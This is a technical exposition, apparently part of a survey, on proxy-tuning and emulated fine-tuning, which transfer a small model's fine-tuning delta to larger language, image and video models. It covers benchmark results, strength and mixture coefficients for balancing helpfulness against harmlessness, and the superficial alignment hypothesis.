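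### Why code went wrong

Proxy-tuning was weakest on code, where the 7-billion-parameter code model did better by itself in three of four comparisons. On CodexEval, the small code model solved 68.9% of the problems, while the proxy-tuned 13-billion model solved 65.7%. The proxy-tuned 70-billion model beat the small model there by less than two points. On DS-1000, both proxy-tuned models did worse than the small code model.

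To explain this, Liu and colleagues treat the combination as the small code model plus the up-scaling delta. That delta comes from general pre-training, and they suggest that more general pre-training doesn't help a model that has already specialised in a domain.

Size did help when the larger models had the specialised training themselves. Meta's 13-billion-parameter code model solved 78.6% of the CodexEval problems, and its 70-billion-parameter one solved 89.2%. The reweighted model therefore seems to lack what a large model learns from code. Code Llama's fine-tuning was more like a second round of pre-training, first on general code and then on Python. The small model's delta therefore contains a good deal of knowledge as well as behaviour, but only as much as a 7-billion-parameter model could absorb. The up-scaling delta may also shift the small code model's output back towards that of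 a general-purpose model.

### A small reasoning model as guide

The models in these experiments mostly gave short answers. Reasoning models first write a long chain of thought, in which they try an approach, check it and often abandon it. They are a harder test for a method that adjusts one token at a time, because the behaviour has to stay coherent over thousands of tokens.

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, ran this test with a method they call ThinkLogit, which uses the proxy-tuning formula. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, guides Qwen2.5-32B, which is 21 times as large and doesn't normally reason at length. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the small model by fine-tuning a mathematical model from the Qwen family on 800,000 examples of reasoning from its own large model,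 R1.

The reweighted large model was compared with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model of the same size that had been given the same kind of fine-tuning as the small one. The tests include AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and the hardest problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They also include GPQA Diamond, which has doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench, which has programming problems. Each score is the average accuracy over eight attempts.

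| Test | 1.5B reasoning model | 32B base model | ThinkLogit | 32B reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH-500, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 |

The combination beat both of its component models on every test, which proxy-tuning on code had failed to do. On one MATH-500 problem about a cubic polynomial, for example, the small model answered 100 and the large one 55. The combination started to write a program, rejected that approach as unworkable, and switched to another that gave the correct answer, 15.

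ThinkLogit remained far from real fine-tuning, closing 30% of the average gap between the 32-billion-parameter base model and the reasoning model of the same size. Measured from the small reasoning model's score instead, the figure is 35%. The starting point matters much less here than it did for Llama 2 because the small reasoning model and the large base model had similar average scores. It can still matter on individual tests. On AIME 2025, ThinkLogit closed 41% of the gap from the large base model but about 2% of the gap from the small reasoning model, which it beat by 0.4 points, or one more correct answer in 240 attempts.

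The share of the gap closed also depends on which fine-tuned model is used for comparison. Zhang and colleagues also compared ThinkLogit with s1.1-32B, a version of the large model fine-tuned much more lightly, on 1,000 examples, and found that ThinkLogit closed 45% of that gap. In the first version of their paper, they fine-tuned the large model on 10,000 correct solutions written by the 1.5-billion model. Its score on AIME 2025 stayed at 8.3, while ThinkLogit reached 19.2. Reweighting can thus beat a poor fine-tuning run but fall far short of a good one, so a figure for the gap closed is hard to interpret without details of the run.

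Some of the shortfall might arise because the small model was not trained on the kind of mistakes the large one makes. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the small model further on 10,000 pairs of answers. Each pair contained one model's correct solution to a problem and the other model's wrong one, and the training favoured the correct solution. This raised the average score only from 42.5 to 43.5. The score improved in mathematics, the subject of all the training problems, but fell in programming.

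### Imitating reinforcement learning

R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was trained on written examples, but Zhang and colleagues also tried small models trained with reinforcement learning. One started from the mathematical base model and was trained on at most two problems. Its delta raised Qwen2.5-32B from 14.6 to 17.5 on AIME 2024 and from 8.3 to 11.2 on AIME 2025. The other, DeepScaleR-1.5B, started from the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its delta raised the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 45.8 to 47.5 on AIME 2024 and from 35.0 to 37.9 on AIME 2025.

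Each of these gains is four to seven more correct answers in 240 attempts, so much of it could be due to chance. It is mildly encouraging that all four results improved. The first version of the paper reports a more convincing rise on the harder MATH-500 problems, from 50.8 to 61.1 with the first of the two small models, but no change on AMC. The comparison did not include a directly trained 32-billion-parameter model, so it is unknown how much of the gap the method closed.

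Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make that comparison in *RAST*, using Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a version of each that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning alone. Because a trained version exists at every size, they could vary the size of the models used to compute the delta separately from the size of the base model it was applied to. They tested each combination on six sets of maths problems, with 32 attempts per problem.

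| Large base model | Source of the delta | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 with the delta | MATH-500, directly trained | Gap closed, average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 14B | 68.6 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 84.8% |
| 32B | 7B | 68.6 | 79.0 | 81.3 | 63.4% |
| 14B | 7B | 63.8 | 77.4 | 78.2 | 83.9% |

These are the closest imitations of reinforcement learning in any of the studies, but the percentages are again measured from the large base model. Averaged over the six tests, the directly trained 14-billion-parameter model scored 53.5, the 32-billion base model with the 14-billion delta scored 56.2, and the directly trained 32-billion model scored 58.8. The combination therefore closes about half the gap between the two trained models' scores. It falls furthest behind direct training on the hardest test, AIME 2024, where it scored 18.3 against 27.6.

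When Ouyang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, the 32-billion model with the 14-billion delta matched or beat the directly trained model on all six tests. They suggest that mixing several models makes the attempts more varied. A user who can generate many answers and check them may therefore do as well with reweighting as with direct training.

Ouyang and colleagues also transferred a delta from Llama 3.1 8B to the 70B base model. Accuracy on GSM rose from 56.1 to 82.2, but accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only from 0 to 2.8. On code, a delta from a 7B model trained with reinforcement learning raised a 14B Qwen model's average from 62.1 to 66.5. It is unclear whether this is a success where proxy-tuning had failed, because they don't report the 7B code model's own score. The same comparison with the small tuned model revealed proxy-tuning's failure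 with Code Llama. ThinkLogit's result on LiveCodeBench is better evidence that code itself is not the obstacle, because it includes scores for both the small and large models.

### The same arithmetic on images and video

A flow model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, the network computes a velocity, the direction and speed at which the image should change. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, take the difference between a small image model's velocities before and after reinforcement learning and add it to the velocity of a large model that had no such training.

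This addition corresponds to multiplying by a ratio of probabilities, as in EFT. Xie and colleagues prove that it is exact at any single level of noise. Over the whole series of steps it is an approximation, as is token-by-token reweighting of text, because both use the small pair's estimate of how generation will turn out in place of the large model's own.

The models were the medium and large versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which have 2.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. On GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number and place, the large model's score rose from 0.68 to 0.90. Most of the improvement came from positions, such as a zebra to the right of a bed, where the score rose from 0.28 to 0.91. The small trained model scored 0.93, so it remained the better choice for this purpose alone. In a second experiment, with a delta trained on people's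 preferences between images, the large model beat the small trained one on three of four quality measures.

The method also worked between two versions of the image model FLUX of equal size but different fine-tuning. The second version gained 70% as much on a human-preference score as the first had gained from reinforcement learning. For video, a delta from a 1.3-billion-parameter model raised a 14-billion-parameter model's preference score from 0.229 to 0.284, slightly above the trained small model's 0.278.

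All these comparisons are with the small trained model. Xie and colleagues did not train the large models directly, so nobody knows how much of the gap to a fine-tuned large model their method closes. They multiplied the difference by 2 for GenEval and by 3 for the preference experiment on Stable Diffusion, whereas proxy-tuning, ThinkLogit and RAST used a multiplier of 1 for their main results.

### When the transfer works

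EFT would reproduce direct fine-tuning exactly if the small and large models had the same behaviour delta, so Ouyang and colleagues measured how similar the deltas are. They ran 50 solutions by the trained 32-billion-parameter model through the other models and computed each pair's delta at every token. They compared the deltas by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The more similar two deltas were, the more of the gap the transfer closed.

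A delta also works better when it comes from a model closer in size to the large one. The 7-billion delta closed 84% of the gap for the 14-billion model but only 63% for the 32-billion one. Judging by the individual scores, the 1.5-billion delta closed an average of about 27% for the 32-billion model, close to the 30% that ThinkLogit achieved with models of the same sizes. The 27% may be too low, because the 1.5-billion model was trained with a different prompt format from the one in the test. Still, in two studies with different kinds of fine-tuning, a delta from a model about a twentieth of the size closed less than a third of the gap.

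Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, compared a wider range of pairs. They trained the large model towards the distribution that EFT aims at, so that it could then run without the small ones. *Proxy OPD* (2026) describes a similar procedure that runs reinforcement learning only on the small model and then trains the resulting change into the large one. Training can fail for reasons that don't affect reweighting, so these results apply to EFT only by analogy.

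Wu and colleagues' main target was an 8-billion-parameter model from the newer Qwen3 family, which averaged 18.4 on eight mathematics competitions. The delta from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with reinforcement learning raised this to 45.3, a gain of 26.8 points, almost identical to the small model's own. A delta from supervised fine-tuning also passed on the small model's full gain of 18 points. With the delta from a 1.7-billion-parameter pair, the large model gained 10 points, compared with the small model's 16.

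They also tried up-scaling deltas, which are differences between base models of different sizes, but these hardly helped. Three such deltas within the Qwen3 family changed the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 3.4, 0.0 and −1.0 points. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' explanation for the failure on code, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. In two of the three cases, the larger model was only about a point better than the smaller one, so there was very little improvement to transfer.

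Deltas from Qwen3 models mostly failed on the older Qwen2.5 models, changing scores by −2.5 to +2.7 points. In the other direction, a pair from the Qwen2.5 generation raised the Qwen3 model's score by 32 points. The distance between the base models' probabilities did not predict which transfers would succeed. Wu and colleagues partly repaired the failures by replacing the Qwen3 base model in the ratio with a Qwen2.5 one, which gave gains of 2 to 7 points. But that ratio is no longer a behaviour delta, because it mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the difference between two generations of pre-training.

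A small model can sometimes guide a large one from a different family. Zhang and colleagues used their 1.5-billion Qwen reasoning model to guide models from the Llama, OLMo and EXAONE families, after matching up the vocabularies. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose in all three cases, by as much as 25.9 points for EXAONE. These large models already had some fine-tuning, and the problems were easier than the competition problems used with the Qwen2.5 models. Two of the three Qwen2.5 models that failed to benefit had solved fewer than 2% of the competition problems to begin with, so they may have had too little ability for a delta to draw out.

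Even with a suitable pair, applying the delta too early or too weakly can make the large model perform worse than if it were left untouched. In their first version, Zhang and colleagues did not apply the delta for the first 100 tokens, because guiding the large model from the start tended to make it repeat itself. Without this delay, accuracy on AMC fell from 62.2 to 50.9, below the untouched model's 57.2. Halving the delta's strength reduced accuracy to 36.6, even though the solutions were nearly three times as long as the untouched model's. Ouyang and colleagues, however, got reasonably good results on MATH-500 with strengths from 0.3 to 1.5. Their delta came from reinforcement learning on the base model, which may change a model less than training it on 800,000 examples of another model's reasoning.

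## Adjusting strength and mixture while the model writes

A developer who fine-tunes a model with a KL penalty has to choose the penalty's strength before training starts. If the resulting model is too cautious or not cautious enough, the developer has to train it again. EFT keeps the behaviour delta separate from the base model until the program chooses a token. The program can therefore strengthen the delta, weaken it or mix it with another one, and can do so differently for each user, prompt or token.

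Let $L$ be the large base model's log-probability for a token, $F$ the small fine-tuned model's and $S$ the small base model's. Plain EFT computes $L + F - S$. Researchers have added a coefficient to this sum in three ways.

| Coefficient | Score before the final softmax | At 0 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | $L + \alpha(F - S)$ | Large base model | Plain EFT |
| $\beta_{\text{up}}$ | $F + \beta_{\text{up}}(L - S)$ | Small fine-tuned model | Plain EFT |
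| λ | $L + \lambda(F_{\text{help}} - S) + (1-\lambda)(F_{\text{safe}} - S)$ | EFT with the harmless delta | EFT with the helpful delta |

Alpha multiplies the behaviour delta, and $\beta_{\text{up}}$ multiplies the up-scaling delta. Lambda mixes the behaviour deltas of two fine-tuned models, here one trained to be helpful and one to be harmless. Mitchell and colleagues write $\beta_{\text{up}}$ as plain β, but the subscript distinguishes it from the unrelated constant β in the KL penalty.

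The Yo-Yo Ma example shows how α and $\beta_{\text{up}}$ differ. These are the results for the first version of the example, in which fine-tuning treated the two cities alike.

| | 1955 | Paris | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (large base model) | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| $\beta_{\text{up}}$ = 0 (small fine-tuned model) | 4% | 48% | 48% |
| Both at 1 (plain EFT) | 4% | 86.4% | 9.6% |
| α = 1.5 | 0.7% | 89.4% | 9.9% |
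| $\beta_{\text{up}}$ = 1.5 | 3.2% | 93.3% | 3.5% |

Raising α to 1.5 makes the year even less likely and leaves the odds of Paris against Beijing at nine to one. Raising $\beta_{\text{up}}$ to 1.5 hardly affects the year but triples the odds to 27 to one. Here α adjusts behaviour and $\beta_{\text{up}}$ adjusts knowledge, but the two separate this cleanly only because the invented behaviour delta contains no knowledge and the invented up-scaling delta contains no behaviour.

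### Alpha and the KL penalty

Multiplying the behaviour delta by α has the same effect as dividing the constant in the KL penalty by α. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, proved this from the formula for the best policy. Raising its factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$ to the power α gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/\alpha}\right)$$

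which is the best policy for a penalty constant of β/α. In the earlier two-answer example, where training with β at 1 gave the better answer 90%, setting α to 2 raises that to 99%, as training with β at 0.5 would. Setting α to 0.5 lowers it to 75%, as training with β at 2 would.

In EFT, a larger α therefore lets the result move further from the large base model in pursuit of the small pair's implicit reward.

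The proof covers whole answers and assumes that training reaches the best policy. Applying the delta token by token to its own base model is exact at α = 1, but generally not at other strengths. For example, if fine-tuning moved two tokens from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the normaliser for that step is 1.64 at α = 2, compared with 1 at α = 1.

Liu, Guo and colleagues therefore compared reweighted models with models retrained at the matching penalty. They trained T5-Large, a fairly small Google model, to summarise Reddit posts, using a penalty β of 0.1. They then reweighted it with values of α from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2, a larger Google model, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The reweighted and retrained models generally had similar win rates, even for α above 1. Some models reweighted with a higher α also beat the original model, and retraining confirmed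 that the original penalty had been too strong. A developer could use α to find a good penalty and then retrain only once.

This is good evidence that α can replace the penalty, but in these experiments the delta came from a model the same size as the reference model. When the delta comes from a smaller model, the result also depends on how well the delta transfers.

If α is too high, the text degrades. Liu, Guo and colleagues asked Zephyr-7b, an openly available chat model, how to make a fake credit card. At α = 0, it gave instructions. At 1/6, it disapproved of crime but still offered a general overview. At 1, it advised against the idea. At 10, it still gave a warning, but with misspelled words and missing spaces.

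In another example, a model had to rewrite arguments about student debt as prose without adding anything. With α near 0, it added a claim about low-income borrowers. At α = 2, it kept to the given arguments. At α = 5, it copied them word for word and inserted stray characters. Copying helps avoid additions, so the stronger delta maximised the reward, but the model no longer rewrote the arguments as the task required.

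### More truthful, less informative

In the proxy-tuning paper, Liu and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA, using the delta from the small Llama 2 chat model. The share of true answers rose steadily with α, while the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a little of the delta helps the base model address the question, while too much makes it decline to answer. Refusals raise the truth score and lower the informativeness score. They also suggest that fine-tuning makes a model keep to the facts when a question is misleading. Both effects raise the truth score, so that score alone can't be used to tell them apart. Refusals explained little of the 70-billion-parameter model's advantage in truthfulness at α = 1, but they probably explain more of the gains at higher values of α.

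The best α therefore depends on how acceptable refusals are. A service that gives medical information might accept more refusals to avoid false answers, whereas someone brainstorming story ideas would want a lower α.

*ProxyThinker* (2025) tested values of α between 0.1 and 1.5 on problems that combine images and mathematics, with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model guiding a 32-billion-parameter model. The best value raised the score from 39.2% in the main experiment to 40.3% on MathVision, and from 55.1% to 57.2% on MathVerse. These small gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the best α was chosen on the same benchmarks. As α approached 1.5, the score moved towards that of the small reasoning model.

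As α grows, the formula approaches a rule that always picks the token whose probability fine-tuning multiplied by the largest factor, however unlikely that token was, so very high values tend to produce broken text. *ProxyThinker* instead interprets the small model as increasingly dominating the output as α grows, and its chart places the small model at α = ∞, but the formula does not approach the small fine-tuned model.

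### Amplified up-scaling

Mitchell and colleagues tested values of $\beta_{\text{up}}$ above 1 to see whether exaggerating the difference between a large and a small base model would improve up-scaling further. They used Llama 2 and the HumanEval programming problems.

| Model | Share of problems solved | Problems solved out of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 12.8% | 21 |
| 70B base | 20.7% | 34 |
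| Up-scaled, $\beta_{\text{up}}$ = 1.0 | 22.0% | 36 |
| Up-scaled, $\beta_{\text{up}}$ = 1.2 | 24.4% | 40 |
| Up-scaled, $\beta_{\text{up}}$ = 1.5 | 25.6% | 42 |
| 70B chat | 28.0% | 46 |

With $\beta_{\text{up}}$ at 1.5, up-scaling closes 84% of the gap between the two chat models, while the 70-billion-parameter base model alone closes 52%. Plain up-scaling solved only two more problems than that base model, and amplification added another six. The number of problems solved rises steadily with $\beta_{\text{up}}$, which is encouraging, but a gain of six problems out of 164 could easily be partly luck.

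Some of the gain may also come from sharper probabilities. Mitchell and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which occasionally produces unlikely tokens, and a single wrong token can break a program. Where the large base model gives its most likely token a higher probability than the small one does, raising $\beta_{\text{up}}$ shifts probability towards that token, much as a lower temperature would. Testing the 70-billion-parameter base model at lower temperatures would show how much of the improvement depends on the small models.

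On ELI5 questions, higher values of $\beta_{\text{up}}$ reduced factual errors almost to the level of the 70-billion-parameter chat model. Helpfulness also fell, but stayed above that of the 7-billion-parameter chat model. It probably fell because $\beta_{\text{up}}$ amplifies every difference between the base models, including differences in how they continue a document. If the large base model is more likely than the small one to follow an answer with text from a web page, amplification will make such text more likely in the output. The chat model's log-probability keeps a coefficient of 1, so it may no longer be enough to prevent this.

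### Extreme ratios on rare tokens

The up-scaling ratio can be enormous for a token to which both base models assign a very low probability. Such tokens rarely appear in training, so a model's probabilities for them can be wrong by a large factor. Suppose the small fine-tuned model and the large base model each assign a stray symbol a probability of one in 100,000, while the small base model assigns it one in 100 million. The ratio is 1,000, so the symbol's score rises to about 1%. If this happened at every step, a 300-token answer would contain about three stray symbols. With $\beta_{\text{up}}$ at 1.5, the factor would be about 32,000 and the symbol's probability about 24%.

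Mitchell and colleagues tested a way to limit this. They list tokens from most to least likely under the small fine-tuned model, stopping once the probabilities sum to more than a threshold $p$. They apply the up-scaling ratio only to tokens in this set. For all other tokens they set the ratio to 1, which keeps the small fine-tuned model's score. The cut-off in contrastive decoding, described in *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), is stricter because it gives excluded tokens a score of minus infinity.

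| Threshold | Factual errors per prompt | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

A threshold of 0.95 reduced errors by 0.011 per prompt, or about one fewer error in every 90 answers, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The lower thresholds produced more errors than no truncation, and helpfulness hardly changed. Extreme ratios therefore seem to have caused few problems in plain up-scaling, although they might matter more with amplification.

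A low threshold could increase errors by blocking useful corrections. If the small fine-tuned model assigns 85% probability to a wrong city and 10% to the right one, a threshold of 0.8 excludes the right city from the set. The program then ignores the large base model's preference for the right city, although this is the kind of error up-scaling should help correct.

### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

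Some requests force a choice between helping the user and avoiding harm, such as Mitchell and colleagues' example of someone who asks how to steal a neighbour's guitars. Ordinary fine-tuning fixes the balance between the two in advance, but the program can change it for each answer by adjusting λ.

They used DPO to train two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, one on people's preferences for helpful answers and the other on preferences for harmless ones. Mixing their deltas gives

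$$p \propto \pi^{N}_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{help}}}{\pi^{M}_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\lambda}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}}{\pi^{M}_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{1-\lambda}$$

If $N$ equals $M$, the base model cancels, leaving a weighted geometric average of the two fine-tuned models. With a larger base model, the formula up-scales that average.

Suppose the answer to the question about the guitars can begin with "First", which starts a set of instructions, "Sorry", which starts a refusal, or "Instead", which starts a suggestion to borrow or buy one. The probabilities in this example are invented.

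| | First | Sorry | Instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Small base model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Small helpful model | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Small harmless model | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Helpful ratio | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Harmless ratio | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Result at λ = 1 | 69.6% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
| Result at λ = 0.5 | 31.3% | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| Result at λ = 0 | 5.9% | 56.5% | 37.6% |

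At λ = 0.5, the combined ratio is the square root of the product of the two ratios, which is 0.4 for "First", 0.4 for "Sorry" and 1.6 for "Instead". Multiplying these by the large base model's probabilities gives 0.20, 0.12 and 0.32. Dividing each by their sum, 0.64, gives the percentages in the table.

"Instead" is more likely in the even mixture than with either delta alone, because both kinds of fine-tuning favoured it. A program that used the helpful delta for half its answers and the harmless delta for the rest would begin with "Instead" only about 33% of the time. Multiplying the ratios favours answers that are reasonably likely under both models. But "First" still has a probability of 31% in the mixture, and instructions for theft are a natural continuation of it, so an intermediate λ can be a poor compromise for a dangerous request.

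Mitchell and colleagues tried a range of mixtures on Anthropic-HH prompts and had GPT-4 estimate both helpfulness and harm. The results formed a smooth curve, with more helpful mixtures giving more harmful answers. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter base model with the 70-billion-parameter one made the mixtures more helpful at the same rate of harmful answers. The experiment shows that λ controls the trade-off, but unlike Liu, Guo and colleagues' test of α, it doesn't compare the mixtures with models trained for each balance.

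Someone still has to choose λ. Chittepu and colleagues instead have the developer set a limit on average harm, then calculate the coefficient from that limit. Their coefficient is the penalty on harm, and their scores come from trained models of helpfulness and harm rather than from behaviour deltas. The base model writes several answers to each of a small set of prompts, and both models score them. Reweighting these answers gives an estimate of the average harm for any penalty. The estimate never rises as the penalty grows, so a simple search finds the smallest penalty that keeps the estimate within the limit.

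For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, that penalty was 0.6. When the program generated several complete answers and kept the highest-scoring one, smaller penalties let harm exceed the limit and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. The method was less successful for token-by-token steering, where every method tested was less helpful than the model after supervised fine-tuning, though also less harmful. A limit on average harm can also permit a few very harmful answers if most others are harmless.

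Chittepu and colleagues found a problem with using a language model to judge such trade-offs. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for scores from two models that were each trained to rate one of these qualities. GPT-4o-mini seemed to rate overall quality both times, and its ratings hardly changed with the penalty. If GPT-4 had the same tendency, the frontier that Mitchell and colleagues measured would understate the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

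### Choosing the strength at every token

*On Giant's Shoulders* sets α automatically for each token. It assumes that fine-tuning would move a large model's probabilities as far as it moved the small model's. At each step, the method measures the KL divergence between the small fine-tuned and small base models in both directions, then tries up to 20 values of α to find one that moves the large model by about the same amount. In most cases α is between 0 and 2. On arithmetic problems, α varied widely from token to token.

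In the paper's tests on five tasks with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, the method did better than fixed α values of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. With deltas from 7-billion-parameter models, its average score was 46.1, compared with 44.4 for proxy-tuning at α = 1 and 47.8 for direct fine-tuning.

The paper reports that this closes 96.4% of the gap, but that figure is 46.1 divided by 47.8. By the same calculation, the base model, which scored 29.9, would already have closed 63%. Measured from the small fine-tuned models' average of 44.1, the adaptive method closed 54% of the gap and proxy-tuning closed 8%. The adaptive method therefore closed less of the gap than the paper reports, but its advantage over a fixed α is much larger than in the published percentages.

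Matching the distance does not guarantee a useful change. With deltas from 1.1-billion-parameter models, the adaptive method lowered the large model's score on MMLU from 51.3 to 48.3 and on TruthfulQA from 46.1 to 37.1. Proxy-tuning scored lower still, at 39.9 and 31.5, and α = 0 would have been better than either method. The rule cannot separate harmful deltas from useful ones because it depends only on how far the probabilities move.

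In another of the paper's experiments, the program chose at each step among deltas from four 7-billion-parameter specialists, in arithmetic, trivia, summarising and truthful answers. It scored 34.9 on arithmetic, close to the arithmetic specialist's 37.1. But on trivia it scored 22.5, compared with 36.5 for the large base model alone and 52.1 for the trivia specialist. On MMLU, which none of the four specialists had trained for, it scored 51.3, the same as the base model alone. Mixing two deltas in fixed proportions for a known purpose is evidently much easier than finding the right specialist for an unknown task.

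*DLLG* (2026) trains a small additional model to choose the weights. At each token, this model takes the internal states of all the specialist models as input and predicts a separate weight for each specialist's logits. Unlike a rule based on distance, it can learn from examples which weights are useful, but it requires training and access to the models' internals, which plain EFT does not.

### Steering only where the model is uncertain

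A program can also choose when to steer and leave most tokens alone. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, do this with a trained model that predicts how good an answer will be, so their results apply to behaviour deltas only by analogy. Their program measures the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_{t} p(t)\log p(t)$$

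Entropy is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. The program steers only when the entropy exceeds a threshold. The best threshold was usually about 1.0, slightly less than the entropy of three equally likely tokens.

Hu and colleagues tested models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. In nearly every case, steering between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best results. Steering the same number of randomly chosen tokens worked less well. Harmful prompts made the models more uncertain, so the program steered more often on them without a separate safety threshold.

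When the program steered every token, increasing the strength sometimes made answers worse, as it did on general instructions with the Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Steering fewer tokens allowed greater strength without the same damage. Hu and colleagues attribute the damage to noise in the predictions and to conflict with the base model's own probabilities.

EFT may benefit less from this kind of selection, because up-scaling already leaves most of the small fine-tuned model's predictions almost unchanged. Selecting by entropy could also miss important tokens. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a token chosen with little uncertainty can still have a large effect on the rest of the answer. For instance, a base model may assign a high probability to continuing a list of hateful statements with another one. A program that steered only at uncertain tokens would leave that prediction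 unchanged, although correcting it is one of the main reasons for fine-tuning.

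## Style, knowledge or reasoning: what the behaviour delta contains

A program can leave most tokens unsteered because fine-tuning barely changes the probabilities at most positions in an answer. Some researchers infer from this that fine-tuning teaches a model a style, while its knowledge comes from pre-training. If they are right, a small pair's behaviour delta should contain nearly everything a large base model needs to become a good assistant.

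### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this idea its name, the superficial alignment hypothesis, and its usual wording. The hypothesis is that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and capabilities from pre-training, and that alignment, meaning fine-tuning the model into an assistant, only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can write in many formats, such as an encyclopedia entry or a forum argument, and on this view fine-tuning selects the helpful reply.

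If this is true, fine-tuning should need only a small set of examples. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. It also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

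But the converse of the prediction does not follow, because a few examples might also teach a model a new skill. The people who compared the answers did not judge facts and presentation separately. A thousand examples also left some of the behaviour unlearned. The training set had 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and the model responded safely to only six of ten test prompts with malicious intent.

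The hypothesis has a strong version and a weak one. According to the strong version, fine-tuning changes only the form of answers, so a fine-tuned model has no facts or skills that its base model lacked. One clear counterexample would refute it. According to the weak version, fine-tuning as developers usually practise it adds little compared with pre-training. This version allows exceptions, but testing it requires a way to measure "little".

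Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. If the program can use a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity of reaching a score $s$ on task $T$ is

$$C(T_s \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge s\,\}$$

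Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one once a pre-trained model is available. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or extra weights, so the same measure can compare different ways of adapting a model. Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length.

Without adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM arithmetic problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of the largest, OLMo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program that small can't contain much arithmetic, so most of the ability must have been in the base model. This strongly supports the weak version.

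The 545 bytes of added information could describe facts as well as style, because the measure counts bits regardless of what they describe. For example, the name of a city's new mayor would fit. The same experiments give some evidence against the strong claim that fine-tuning teaches only style. The best program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for the base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, solved 58.4% of the GSM problems, compared with 82.8% for its developers' fine-tuned version. The developers' fine-tuning data included the benchmark's training problems, which may explain part of the difference.

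### Counting the tokens that change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely token. At every position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked how highly the chat model's next token ranked in the base model's probabilities.

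The base model ranked the token chosen by the fine-tuned model first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were often words such as "However", "cannot" and "Here", but in an answer about dogs, "Chihuahua" and the figures for the breed's size were also the base model's first choices. The two models differed most at the start of an answer. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

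One can set out the argument from these figures as follows:

1. At most positions, the base model would choose the same token as the fine-tuned model.
2. The tokens on which they differ are mostly matters of style.
3. A difference at a few stylistic tokens is a superficial difference.

It would follow that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially.

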